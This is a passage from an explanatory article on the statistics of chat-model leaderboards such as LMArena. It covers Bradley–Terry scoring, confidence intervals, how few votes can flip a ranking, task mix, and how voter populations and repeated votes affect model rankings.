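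The drawback of reweighting is that votes on rarely drawn pairs become very influential. In the changed example, 35 battles between X and Z count as much as 400 between Y and Z. With only 35 battles, the true rate at which X beats Z could easily be anywhere from 41% to 74%.

Chiang and colleagues also wanted margins of error that would hold up if the formula was wrong. The usual margin assumes that the fitted win rates are correct and works out from them how much votes should vary. Their alternative, the *sandwich* estimate, measures how far the votes actually fall from the predictions:

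V = A⁻¹ B A⁻¹

V is the estimated variance of the strengths, A measures how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak, and B measures the observed prediction errors. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, A and B agree in large samples and the formula reduces to the usual one. Chiang and colleagues compared this "sandwich" method in simulations with the bootstrap, which refits the scores on many random redraws of the votes, and chose the sandwich because its intervals were smaller in large samples. Arena-Rank also calculates its intervals directly from a formula instead of using the bootstrap, which helps make it over 30 times faster than the old code.

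These intervals protect against a wrong estimate of the noise, but the score can still be misleading. With a million votes in the same proportions, the interval around X's 15-point lead over Y would be tiny, yet the fit would still predict that users choose X over Y 52% of the time, when they actually do so 60% of the time. Anyone comparing two particular models should also look at their direct battles, if there are enough.

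Circular preferences are an extreme case. If voters choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each time by 60 to 40, and every pair has the same number of battles, a Bradley–Terry fit gives the three models identical scores. It then wrongly predicts 50% for every pair, and more votes wouldn't correct this. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) cites such cycles as one reason Bradley–Terry rankings can be biased, but that doesn't establish how common they are among Arena's models.

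Frauen and colleagues propose estimating the win rates first, without assuming that they result from a single strength number for each model, and then choosing how to summarise them. One summary is the *Borda score*, a model's average win rate against all the others, with each opponent counted equally. Another is *rank centrality*, the share of time a hypothetical user would spend with a model if they kept switching, moving to each rival in proportion to how often it beats the current model.

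The two summaries rank X and Y differently on the changed example. Y has the higher Borda score, 60.0% against 58.6% for X, but X comes first under rank centrality, with 37.5% of the user's time against 34.5% for Y. Y's Borda score is higher because Y beats the weak model Z so often, while rank centrality gives more weight to X's wins over Y. Neither ranking is a mistake, and Frauen and colleagues cite research on voting theory that found no ranking method best on every criterion.

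Frauen and colleagues' method uses machine learning to estimate how win rates vary with the prompt, and it can supplement scarce human votes with an AI judge's predictions. A correction then removes the errors these estimates would introduce into the scores, so the confidence intervals stay valid. But the method also assumes that every pair of models has some chance of being compared on every kind of prompt, which isn't true of a current model and one that left the site years ago. The Bradley–Terry model can still compare those two through a chain of shared opponents, but it relies on the assumption that Frauen and colleagues want to avoid.

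### Adding other influences to the fit

A milder remedy is to keep the strengths and add terms for other things that might affect a vote:

ln(odds that i beats j) = βᵢ − βⱼ + γz

Here z, called a *covariate*, describes a difference between the two sides of the battle, and γ is the effect of that difference, which the computer estimates together with the strengths. In battles that interrupt a direct chat, for example, z could be 1 if only model i comes from the company whose model wrote the earlier messages, −1 if only model j does, and 0 otherwise. If that advantage let a model win 52% of battles against an equally strong rival, γ would be ln(52/48), or 0.08. That equals about 14 points, nearly the gap between first and third place in mid-November.

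With the term included, the scores estimate how the models would compare if neither had the advantage. Arena-Rank uses terms of the same form for answer length and formatting. Arena's post also describes an extended version in which each side of a battle can have several parts, each with its own strength. Agent Arena, a related project, used this version to rank models together with the tools and software frameworks they ran on. If the same model appears with different tools, the fit can estimate how much the model and the tools each contributed to its success. When data are scarce, a penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme.

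### How few votes can change the winner

Confidence intervals describe how much a score might change with a fresh sample of votes. *Dropping Just a Handful* examines how few of the existing votes someone would have to delete to change the models' order. Trying every set of votes would take too long, so the method estimates each vote's influence on the gap between two models, deletes the most influential ones and refits the scores to check whether the order changes. The refit confirms every reversal the method reports, but the method may miss some.

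In a set of 57,477 votes, deleting two was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview past GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13b (ranked 43rd) in one and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th) in the other. Upsets like these have the most influence because a vote affects a score more when the result is further from the prediction. If a model has a predicted 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down nine times as hard as a win pushes it up. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, labeled both votes as different from what a typical user would prefer.

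Deleting two votes could change first place mostly because the two GPT-4 models were almost level. For a model with 5,000 battles, deleting one such upset would typically raise the score by about a sixth of a point. In the same test, deleting 17 of 109,892 basketball games could change the top team in an NBA ranking, so first place can be fragile in rankings that don't use chat votes too. Rankings based on AI judges were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on people.

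The test adds information that the intervals don't give, because collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem it measures. Suppose two models are 10 points apart and have only met each other. The leader wins 51.4% of the votes, and deleting 2.9% of all votes, all of them wins for the leader, would make the result a tie. That percentage is the same for ten thousand votes as for ten million, but the confidence interval is much narrower for ten million. With enough votes, a tiny gap can be far larger than chance would explain and still depend on a small share of the votes. *Dropping Just a Handful* found cases where a model was alone in first place even after allowing for its interval, but lost that position when a small share of votes was removed.

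The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions, was much more robust. Changing its top model required deleting 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. *Dropping Just a Handful* suggests that MT-bench's expert judges and carefully designed questions may explain this. But MT-bench compared only six models, and the study also found that rankings are more robust when scores are further apart. GPT-4's lead over the runner-up, Claude-v1, may have been larger than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4.

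## Could the mix of tasks explain the gap?

A gap can be far too large for chance and still depend on what people happened to ask. Suppose model A wins 70% of its coding battles against model B but only 40% of its writing battles. If half the prompts are about code, A wins 55% overall. If only a fifth are, A wins 46% and B is ahead:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%

The models and the voters' tastes are the same in both cases, but the lead switches from B to A when coding makes up more than a third of the prompts.

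Random pairing ensures that A and B get the same prompts, so A's 55% win rate is a fair result for a site where half the prompts are about code. But that mix doesn't match the needs of a publisher whose staff hardly ever ask for code, and the publisher would do better with B.

A different mix of tasks can reverse the gap between two models only if each model leads on some tasks. If model A won 70% of coding battles and 52% of writing battles against model B, it would lead on any mix of the two, and the mix would affect only the size of its lead. How much the mix matters therefore depends on how often the leader differs between tasks for real models.

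### An early test

In 2024 Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's prompts by topic. They turned each prompt into 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, compressed these to five, and grouped prompts with similar numbers. They then used GPT-4-Turbo to name each group based on ten of its prompts. The 600 groups ranged from poetry to medical questions, and the largest held only about 1% of the prompts.

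The researchers took 30 prompts from each of several groups and compared answers from GPT-4-0613 and Llama-2-70b-chat, the two models that answered the snowman request. An AI judge, GPT-4-turbo, picked the winners.

| Topic | GPT-4's win rate | Share of Arena prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Python game programming | 96.7% | 0.2% |
| C/C++ multi-threading | 86.7% | 0.3% |
| SQL database queries | 73.3% | 0.2% |
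| Poetry writing | 66.7% | 1.1% |
| Basic Python | 65.0% | 0.2% |
| Wordplay and linguistics | 58.3% | 0.7% |
| Travel plans | 58.3% | 0.4% |
| Film recommendations | 53.3% | 0.2% |

With 30 prompts, the margin of error on a result near 50% is about 18 percentage points, so the order of the lower rows could easily be due to chance. The difference between game programming and film recommendations is much too large for that. The judge came from the same family as GPT-4-0613 and may have favoured it, but a constant bias would have raised every row equally and couldn't explain the differences between them.

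Difficulty seems to matter as much as subject. GPT-4 won almost every battle about programming a Python game, but it did no better on basic Python than on poetry. It beat Llama on all eight topics, so no mix of them would have put Llama first. But someone who mainly wanted film recommendations would have had little reason to prefer GPT-4.

### How Arena sorts prompts

Six hundred topics are too many to rank models on separately, so Arena publishes rankings for broader categories. Arena's October 2024 post *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* defines a category by the skills that a good answer requires. For example, "write a humorously sarcastic thank-you email" counts as creative writing, but "write a thank-you email" doesn't. For most categories, a language model checks each prompt against a list of criteria. The list for hard prompts has seven, including specificity, problem-solving and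 technical accuracy, and a prompt qualifies if it meets enough of them.

Simpler programs assign battles to other categories. One identifies the language of the prompt. Another finds coding battles by searching both the prompt and the answers for blocks of code, commands and the names of programming languages. Searching the answers is a weakness because the models can affect which battles count as coding. If both answers to the snowman request had been plans without code, that battle might have been left out.

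Arena added an Expert ranking on 5 November 2025 and also ranks models on prompts associated with eight occupational groups, such as software and IT or legal and government work. LocalAimaster's *LMArena 2026* (2026), an unofficial guide, puts the Expert set at 5.5% of prompts and hard prompts at about a third. LMArena explained that a message can have several tags or none, so the categories overlap. Each category ranking applies the usual scoring method to the conversations with that category's tag.

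Automatic sorting makes mistakes. When Arena introduced the creative-writing category, it compared its sorter's labels with those of another AI model that had reasoned through each prompt. The labels matched for 96.1% of the prompts, and the sorter found 96.6% of the prompts that the other model labelled creative. But the other model gave that label to only 66.7% of the prompts the sorter put in the category. These figures imply that the other model labelled about 7.5% of all the prompts creative, while the sorter labelled about 11% creative.

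A ranking for creative writing may therefore include many votes on other tasks. In the opening example, B wins 60% of writing battles. If a third of the battles in the writing category were really about code, the category would show a tie. This is close to the worst case, since the prompts sorted into the wrong category probably resemble creative writing in some way. Still, sorting errors usually make models look more alike across tasks than they are.

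### Models that change places

These scores come from the rankings Arena published on 22 November 2026. The creative-writing ranking used 1.5 million votes and the software and IT ranking used 3.1 million, out of 9.2 million in total.

| Model | Overall | Creative writing | Software and IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 (1st) | 1518 (4th) | 1549 (1st) |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 (2nd) | 1521 (2nd) | 1548 (2nd) |
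| Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 (4th) | 1488 (12th) | 1545 (3rd) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 (5th) | 1518 (3rd) | 1534 (9th) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1502 (8th) | 1525 (1st) | 1527 or less (below 15th) |

Only score differences within a column are meaningful, because each ranking has its own pool of battles. The top models all score higher in the software column, so Carbon's 1549 there doesn't mean that it is better at software than at fiction.

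Muse Wonder and Claude Fable 5.2 behave much like A and B. Muse Wonder leads by 10 points overall and by at least 18 on software, but Fable 5.2 leads by 37 in Arena's creative-writing ranking, a win rate of about 55%. Creative writing makes up 16% of the votes, so Muse Wonder must lead by about 19 points on everything else to be 10 ahead overall. On those figures, the two models would tie for someone whose prompts were about one-third creative writing.

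The category scores are less certain than the overall ones. In mid-November Muse Wonder had 12,696 votes. If 16% of them were for creative writing, its score in that category is based on about 2,000 votes and has a margin of roughly ±15 points. If Fable 5.2 had only about 4,000 votes in total, as Carbon did, its creative writing margin would be around ±27. Fable's 37-point lead would then have a margin of ±31, so it is probably real but could be small. The lead is also one of the most striking reversals among the leading models, and cases picked because they are striking tend to be exaggerated.

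The order of older models also changes with the task. GPT-5.1 (High) ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro overall (79th versus 95th) and in Arena's software ranking (101st versus 132nd), but below it for creative writing (83rd versus 61st).

Changing the mix of tasks is much less likely to reverse a large gap. Granite 4.1 8B, a small and very cheap model, trailed Carbon by 222 points overall, 252 on creative writing and 197 on software. Carbon's expected win rate against it is therefore about 81% on creative writing and 76% on software. Arena also found in 2024 that model rankings were fairly similar across categories, although the coding, maths and hard-prompt rankings resembled each other more than they resembled the creative-writing ranking. The mix is therefore a concern when two models are 10 points apart, but much less of one when they are 200 apart.

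### Expert prompts

LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* (December 2025) compares the general and Expert scores of 139 models. xAI's Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points on general prompts (1465 to 1460) but trailed it by 105 points on Expert prompts (1440 to 1545). With these scores, voters would split about evenly between the two models on general prompts but choose Opus about 65% of the time on Expert prompts.

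The Expert scores are based on relatively few votes. In the first week of December, the top two Anthropic models in the overall ranking had about 8,000 and 8,700 votes. If Expert prompts made up 5.5% of the total, a model with 8,000 votes would have about 440 votes on them, and its Expert score would have a margin of ±32 points. The margin on the gap between two such models is about ±46 points. A 105-point gap is well outside that, although LMArena chose this pair because the contrast was so large.

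The study also compared thinking models, which work through a problem before answering, with other models. The thinking models scored a median of 15 points higher on Expert prompts than on general ones, while the others scored a median of 9 points lower. But the biggest gain, 85 points, was for the version of Opus 4.5 without thinking, compared with about 52 for the thinking version.

Averages by company are even less reliable. Google's models scored 15 points lower on Expert prompts on average, but its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models scored higher. The small, openly released Gemma models pulled the average down by scoring 33 to 70 points lower.

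LMArena describes Expert prompts as the hardest ones from expert users. The person who writes a prompt also casts the vote, so the Expert ranking differs from the general one in both its tasks and its voters. Opus may have gained because it handles hard questions better, because experts have different tastes, or both.

### Arena's mix and other people's

A third of Arena's text votes concern software and IT. That mix may suit a technology company, but it is a poor guide for a primary school choosing a model. Battles drawn from direct chats have added more coding, and the filter on repeated prompts removes some of the greetings common in ordinary use.

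Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar complaint on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025. He argued that tests like Arena lean towards uses that differ from those of Meta's own users, and said that Meta would "index primarily on the products" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He had a reason to play down the ranking, because the version of the model that Meta released ranked below a version tuned for conversation. Whatever his motives, a company with its own chat logs can check the argument by counting how often its users ask for code, recipes or help with an email, and comparing the result with Arena's categories.

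The comparison only works if the same classifier labels both sets of prompts. Otherwise one company might file "explain this error message" under coding and another under general advice, and the two mixes would look different even if the prompts were the same. Both counts also need to use the same unit. A programmer who sends 40 messages in one conversation counts as one user, one conversation or 40 messages, so coding will look more common when messages are counted.

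Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, collected records suited to this comparison. Its chat application occasionally interrupts a conversation with a battle. The researchers analysed 583,043 ordinary prompts, all opening messages sent between October 2024 and September 2025, and 108,176 battle prompts. A language model sorted the users into 12 professions by the latest job title on their résumés, so the researchers could see what lawyers or engineers ask when they aren't comparing models.

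Even within one application, the prompts behind the votes may differ from the prompts people normally send. Scale's users can skip a battle or opt out of battles, so if busy programmers skip more often, code will be under-represented in the votes. Scale's battle prompts also span a longer period, from May 2024 to November 2025, which could explain some of the difference between the two sets. And these users are annotators with résumés on file, so they may use a chatbot differently from the general public.

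### A separate score for each task

The simplest remedy is to rank models only on the task that matters. A novelist can ignore Arena's overall ranking and use the one for creative writing. The cost is precision, as Arena's tables from December 2025 show:

| Ranking | All votes | Top model's votes | Margin | Top model's rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4,722,035 | 13,801 | ±7 | 1–2 |
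| Creative writing | 706,358 | 2,958 | ±12 | 1–2 |
| Legal and government | 274,108 | 326 | ±34 | 1–13 |
| French | 51,497 | 377 | ±33 | 1–23 |

The total number of votes in a category can be misleading. Arena's legal ranking had more than 250,000 votes, but they were spread over 265 models, many of them old. The top model had only 326 votes and could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 13th. In Arena's French ranking, the third-placed model had 209 votes and could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 44th. The creative-writing leader had a wider margin of error than the overall leader but the same range of possible ranks, because it was 23 points ahead of the next model, while the overall leader was 10 ahead.

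Ranking models on narrower tasks is harder still. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the example of SQL, a language for querying databases, which accounted for 0.6% of Arena's prompts. They estimate that a stable SQL ranking would need 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, and that Arena would have to collect around a million votes in total to get them. Even that estimate looks optimistic. Each vote involves two models, so 5,000 votes shared equally among the 130 models in their data would give each model about 77 votes, for a margin of about ±78 points. That would be enough to separate good models from bad ones, but not to rank the leading models against each other.

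Dividing the votes into many categories also gives models more chances to come first by luck. With dozens of rankings and margins of error of 30 points or more, several probably will. A user can avoid most of this problem by picking the category before looking at the results, but it remains when a company searches for a category in which its own model came first.

### Reweighting to a chosen mix

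Most people want a model for several tasks. They can combine the separate results in proportion to their own use:

W = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + …

Here W is the expected win rate for that user, s is a task's share of the user's prompts, and w is the win rate on that task. W can be estimated by labeling a sample of the user's prompts by task, counting each task's share, finding one model's win rate against the other on each task, and averaging those win rates weighted by the shares. The calculation at the start of this section did this with two tasks.

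Reweighting makes the estimate less precise when the target mix is unlike the one behind the votes. Suppose A and B fought 800 battles about code and 200 about writing, and A again won 70% of the coding battles and 40% of the writing battles. On the site's mix, A wins 64%, with a margin of ±2.9 percentage points. On the publisher's mix, which is one-fifth coding, A wins 46%, with a margin of ±5.5 points. The margin nearly doubles because the 200 writing battles now get four-fifths of the weight. The 1,000 votes give the publisher only about as much precision as 320 votes collected on the right mix.

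A no longer has a decisive lead. Its win rate of 46% ±5.5 shows that the two models are close, but not that B is better. More coding votes would barely reduce the margin of error, but another 800 writing battles would cut it to about ±2.5, enough to confirm B's lead if the win rate stayed the same.

The tasks in the formula must not overlap, so an analyst can't simply add up Arena's categories. A request for a rhyming computer program could count as both coding and creative writing, and its votes would then enter the average twice. The analyst has to re-sort the prompts so that each is in exactly one group, or give every prompt its own weight.

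Reweighting also assumes that prompts in the same group are interchangeable. Arena's users may ask for small games, while a bank's staff ask for repairs to a 30-year-old payments system, and a model could be better at one and worse at the other. GPT-4's results on basic Python and on Python games differed by more than 30 percentage points. If a site has no prompts like the bank's, reweighting can't make up for their absence.

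### A ranking for every prompt

Frick and colleagues, a group that included Angelopoulos, developed a method that does without fixed categories. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* trains a language model to read a prompt and predict how every chat model would rank on it:

P(B beats A on prompt z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_B(z) − θ_A(z)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, except that each strength, θ, depends on the prompt z. The ordinary ranking is the special case in which the strengths are the same for every prompt.

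The researchers start with an existing language model and replace the part that produces words with one that produces a number for each chat model. They then train it on up to 1.5 million Arena prompts, each with the pair of chat models compared and the vote, to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Its input never includes the two answers. It learns, for instance, which chat models tend to win on prompts that resemble a request for a horror story. Because it also learns from votes on similar prompts, it can make a prediction for a question about joining SQL tables without thousands of votes on that exact task.

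A firm can then supply a sample of its own prompts. The method predicts the win rates for each prompt, averages them and fits one ordinary set of Bradley–Terry scores to the averages. Averaging each prompt's scores instead would give a different result. If a model has the same score as its rival on one prompt and leads by 400 points on another, its average lead is 200 points, which corresponds to a 76% win rate. But its win rates on the two prompts are 50% and 91%, which average to 70%, equivalent to a lead of about 150 points.

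To test the predictions, Frick and colleagues put a *router* on Arena in January 2025. It sent each prompt to whichever of 34 models had the highest predicted score, and was ranked as if it were a single model. They tried four versions, which collected 8,616 comparisons in all. The best version scored 1389, and all four beat Gemini-exp-1206, the strongest single model available to the router, which scored 1364. The best version wasn't the largest, which they attribute to chance.

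If the same model were best on every prompt, a router could at most have matched it. The router's lead is therefore good evidence that the ranking of models changes from task to task, and that differences found in old votes carry over to new prompts. But the 25-point lead amounts to a win rate of only about 54%, so choosing a model for each prompt brought a modest gain on Arena's mix. The gain was larger when competitors were compared on their weakest categories, where the best router led the best single model by 51 points. The router sent many maths prompts to OpenAI's o1 and many creative ones to Gemini-exp-1206. Arena (2026) released its own router, Max, based on more than five million votes.

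There is less evidence that predicted rankings are accurate for narrow tasks. For Chinese prompts and for maths, the predicted ranking came close to the one from actual votes after averaging over 100 to 250 prompts, but both are large categories with plenty of votes to learn from. Frick and colleagues didn't have enough votes on SQL table joins to check a ranking of models on them, and that shortage of votes is the reason for wanting a prediction. A firm with unusual prompts could run a few hundred battles of its own to check the predicted winner.

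A hospital would need its own staff to cast the votes. A method trained on Arena votes can estimate how Arena's visitors would vote on the hospital's prompts, but the hospital's nurses might prefer different answers.

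## Could the people who vote explain the gap?

Someone trying out new models for fun may enjoy a long, inventive reply, while a nurse on shift may want two lines. If Arena's visitors prefer one model and nurses prefer the other, the gap between the models depends on who votes.

Outsiders know little about who votes on Arena. Chiang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they expected mainly hobbyists and researchers, but they reported no survey. LMArena later listed AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but didn't say how many of each. The clearest clue is that in January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. The released records don't include voters' age, job or education, so nobody outside the company can tell whether programmers cast a tenth of the votes or half.

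Voters could distort a gap in three ways. People choose whether to visit the site and whether to vote, so those who do may have unusual tastes (*self-selection*). Some people vote far more often than others, which gives their tastes extra weight. Different people also bring different tasks, so an apparent difference in taste may come from different prompts. Recruiting voters removes much of the self-selection, but researchers still need to compare people on the same prompts to separate differences in taste from differences in tasks.

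### Choosing the voters

HUMAINE is the largest published attempt to rank chat models with recruited voters. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report that they paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain £9 an hour to compare 28 models. All three work for Prolific, which supplied the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that it matters who votes.

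The researchers recruited people into 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics, such as Hispanic Americans or supporters of Britain's Green Party. One person could belong to several groups, and each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

Participants picked their own topic and typed into a single box that sent each message to two unnamed models, so a follow-up prompted by one model's answer could be a poor fit for the other's. Conversations had to last at least three turns. The median was six, compared with an average of 1.3 on Arena in 2024. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly, and those with three warnings had to leave (under 1.6% of the sample).

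Participants then chose the better model, or a tie, on five dimensions:

- core task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
- trust, ethics and safety
- overall winner

Voters in HUMAINE called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. Ordinary conversations about health, sport or cooking probably give a model few chances to behave unsafely, so HUMAINE provides little evidence about which models people should trust.

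### Weighting to a population

A recruited sample rarely matches the population exactly, so Petrova and colleagues reweighted theirs to match census figures. This works like reweighting tasks, but by groups of people instead of types of prompt. If people over 55 cast 10% of the votes but make up 40% of the population, each of their votes counts four times.

HUMAINE applies the census shares to model strengths instead of single votes. For a given participant, model i's advantage over model j is

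(θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √3

Here θ is a model's general strength, and u is the sum of three adjustments to it, for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps their sum on the same scale as a single adjustment. The fit pulls each adjustment towards zero unless the votes clearly support it, so a few odd votes don't create a large group difference. To score a model for the whole population, Petrova and colleagues average its adjustments, weighted by each group's census share, and add the result to θ.

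Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. Petrova and colleagues then measured how far a model's rank within a group typically was from its overall rank:

| Characteristic | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, shows the age difference best. It ranked first in the United States and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and came first among them in both countries.

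A shift of 2.8 places is easy to overrate because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so a small change in strength could move them several places. The top of the ranking was steadier. Arena's self-selected voters also seem to have liked Gemini 2.5 Pro best. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated preferences from Arena votes and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average appeal of ten leading models from 2025. A model with a strong lead can therefore stay first even when the voters are very different, though a lead of a few points may disappear.

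HUMAINE also doesn't show that age changes people's taste in answers. Participants chose their own topics, so Magistral may have been better at the things younger people asked about. The tasks also differed from Arena's, since technical help made up 2.4% of HUMAINE's conversations, while software and IT account for about a third of Arena's text votes. If a model ranked differently in the two, either the voters or the tasks could be the reason.

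Weighting can correct only for recorded characteristics. Giving people over 55 their proper share doesn't correct for differences between those who do paid online studies and those who don't. Arena's released votes can't be weighted this way because they lack ages and other necessary details.

### People and topics in PRISM

An earlier study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), made a direct comparison with Arena. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, again through Prolific, and 1,396 of them chatted with 21 models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. If one answer scored higher than another, that can count as a win in a battle.

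Kirk and colleagues asked each person to have two conversations about anything, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial. The topics therefore included abortion, religion and the Israel–Palestine conflict as well as recipes and travel.

Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM's results with Arena's for the 14 models that both had tested, using equal numbers of battles for each pair of models. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, while small open models such as Zephyr-7B did better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, the more diverse participants and the different incentives of paid work may explain the difference, but they don't estimate how much each contributed.

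Other results in PRISM show that topics and people could both have contributed. Zephyr-7B did well in the controversial conversations but not in the unguided ones, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. The same people held both kinds of conversation, so the topics must explain much of the reversal. Rankings also differed by region, even when every participant had the same number of conversations of each kind. Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States. Some of these shifts may be chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people were too small to give a stable order among the top ten models.

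The comparison with Arena used all of PRISM's conversations. Using only the unguided ones, whose topics were more like Arena's, could have better shown whether the voters explain the gap. Answer length also differed. PRISM told its models to answer in 50 words or fewer, while answers on Arena averaged 269 tokens, so a model that won Arena votes with thorough explanations had no room for them in PRISM.

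The best evidence that people themselves score differently comes from 40 cases where at least two participants sent the same message and got exactly the same answer. The highest and lowest scores in each case were 35 points apart on average. Three people said "Hello" to Claude 2 or 2.1, got the same greeting and scored it 24, 100 and 1. When one person scored two identical answers, the scores differed by 6 points on average, but those answers usually appeared together, which makes it easier to score them consistently.

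When the prompt and the answer are the same, neither can explain a 35-point difference in scores. But some of the difference may reflect how people use a slider rather than what they like. A harsh rater and a generous one can give the same answer very different scores and still agree about which of two answers is better. A vote between two answers avoids this problem, so people probably disagree less when they vote than these scores suggest.

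### A national comparison site

The French government runs its own version of Arena, called compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*), and about 89% of its data were in French. Anyone can vote without an account. The site publishes a ranking every week and is expanding to other European languages, starting with Danish.

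Schools and universities use compar:IA heavily, and science and education together account for 32% of its prompts. Termignon and colleagues expected a national digital-skills programme to bring in more than 1.5 million students during 2026. Their votes could change the ranking even if the models stayed the same. The site doesn't record age, occupation or education, so its operators can't check whether students vote differently from other users, and they can't weight the results to match the French population.

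compar:IA's French ranking resembles Arena's but doesn't match it. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found in *What Wins a Vote?* that the two had a rank correlation of 0.79 across 49 shared models, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. If language were the main reason for the difference, compar:IA should agree better with Arena's ranking for French prompts, but that correlation was 0.78, across 40 models. This is weak evidence against the language explanation, because Arena's French ranking has few votes for each model, and the resulting noise lowers the correlation.

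The sites also differ in method. In 19% of compar:IA's decisive French votes, the user had picked the two models, and Arena excludes such votes from its ranking. Two Mistral models came second and third out of 116 on the French site but fell to 15th and 24th once Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, so their original ranks may not reflect a national taste. Voters couldn't see the models' names, so they weren't simply backing a French company.

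### Twenty votes from one person

A person who dislikes emoji will probably always vote against responses that use them. Twenty votes from that person are therefore weaker evidence of what people in general like than one vote each from twenty people. The same is true of repeated votes from someone who keeps asking for help with one spreadsheet, since a model that handles it well will keep winning.

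Statisticians measure the loss of information with an inflation factor:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of votes per person, and ρ is the correlation between two votes from the same person. If a person's votes are no more alike than votes from different people, ρ is 0 and the factor is 1. If each person always votes the same way, ρ is 1 and the factor is m, so a person's m votes count as one.

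Suppose a model's score is based on 10,000 votes, 20 from each of 500 people, and ρ is 0.05. The factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the votes carry about as much information as 5,100 independent ones. The margin of error grows by the square root of the factor, from ±6.8 points to about ±9.5.

Uneven voting makes this worse. If 100 of the 500 people cast 80 votes each and the other 400 cast five each, the total is still 10,000. However, m must now be the sum of the squared vote counts divided by the total number of votes, which is 65 rather than 20. The factor rises to 4.2 and the margin to about ±14. A 12-point lead, which exceeds the original margin, falls within this one.

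The problem is probably milder on Arena, because random pairing spreads each person's votes over many models. For one model's score, m is roughly the number of times each person judged that model. The longest session in LMArena's 2025 release had 118 votes. If those votes were spread evenly over the 53 models in the processed data, each model would appear only four or five times. But someone who returns every day could judge a model far more often.

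The usual remedy is to resample people instead of votes. An analyst draws people at random from the list of voters, with repeats allowed, until the new list is as long as the original. The analyst then refits the scores using all the votes from each person drawn. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of a model's scores gives its interval. To compare two models, the analyst does the same with the difference between their scores.

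The sandwich formula can also account for repeated votes from the same person, and it is faster. Its middle term, B, normally squares each vote's prediction error and adds up the squares. The version that clusters by user adds up each person's errors first and then squares the total. Four errors of 1 in the same direction from one person then contribute 16 instead of 4, so consistent individual tastes widen the interval. Both methods need many voters and become unreliable if a few people supply most of the votes.

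Chiang and colleagues calculated their intervals from individual votes, although they used IP addresses to tell users apart when looking for anomalous users. Arena could cluster votes by IP address too, or by account for users who log in. Outsiders could estimate ρ from the 2023 release, which has anonymous user IDs, but not from the 2025 release.

The correction would hardly matter in HUMAINE, because its 119,890 judgments cover five dimensions and so represent about 24,000 comparisons from 23,404 people, barely more than one each. PRISM's main analysis used about 28 battles per person, because rating four answers produces six battles at once. Its comparison with Arena resampled battles rather than people, so the intervals around the GPT models' poor results are probably too narrow.

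Wider intervals don't reduce heavy voters' influence on the score itself. If the 100 busiest people in the example like long answers more than everyone else does, the score will still mostly reflect their taste, because they cast 80% of the votes. An analyst who wants the score to describe the average voter can divide each vote's weight by the number of votes its voter cast, so that each person's votes add up to one.

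### When groups disagree

Suppose three-quarters of voters prefer model X to model Y 60% of the time, while the other quarter choose X only 20% of the time. Overall, X wins exactly half its battles:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

A single ranking would show a tie, even though neither group finds the models equally good. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue that Arena's overall ranking hides disagreements like this one, mainly between people who use different languages. They analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 models from LMArena's 2025 release.

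Moondra and colleagues base their argument partly on the finding that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, each offset by an opposite vote on the same pair. But votes would also cancel if no groups disagreed. If every voter had a 60% chance of choosing X over Y, 100 votes would split about 60 to 40, and 80 of them would cancel. Moondra and colleagues also understate what the overall ranking shows when they equate a 50-point gap with a 53% win rate, since on Arena's scale that gap corresponds to 57%.

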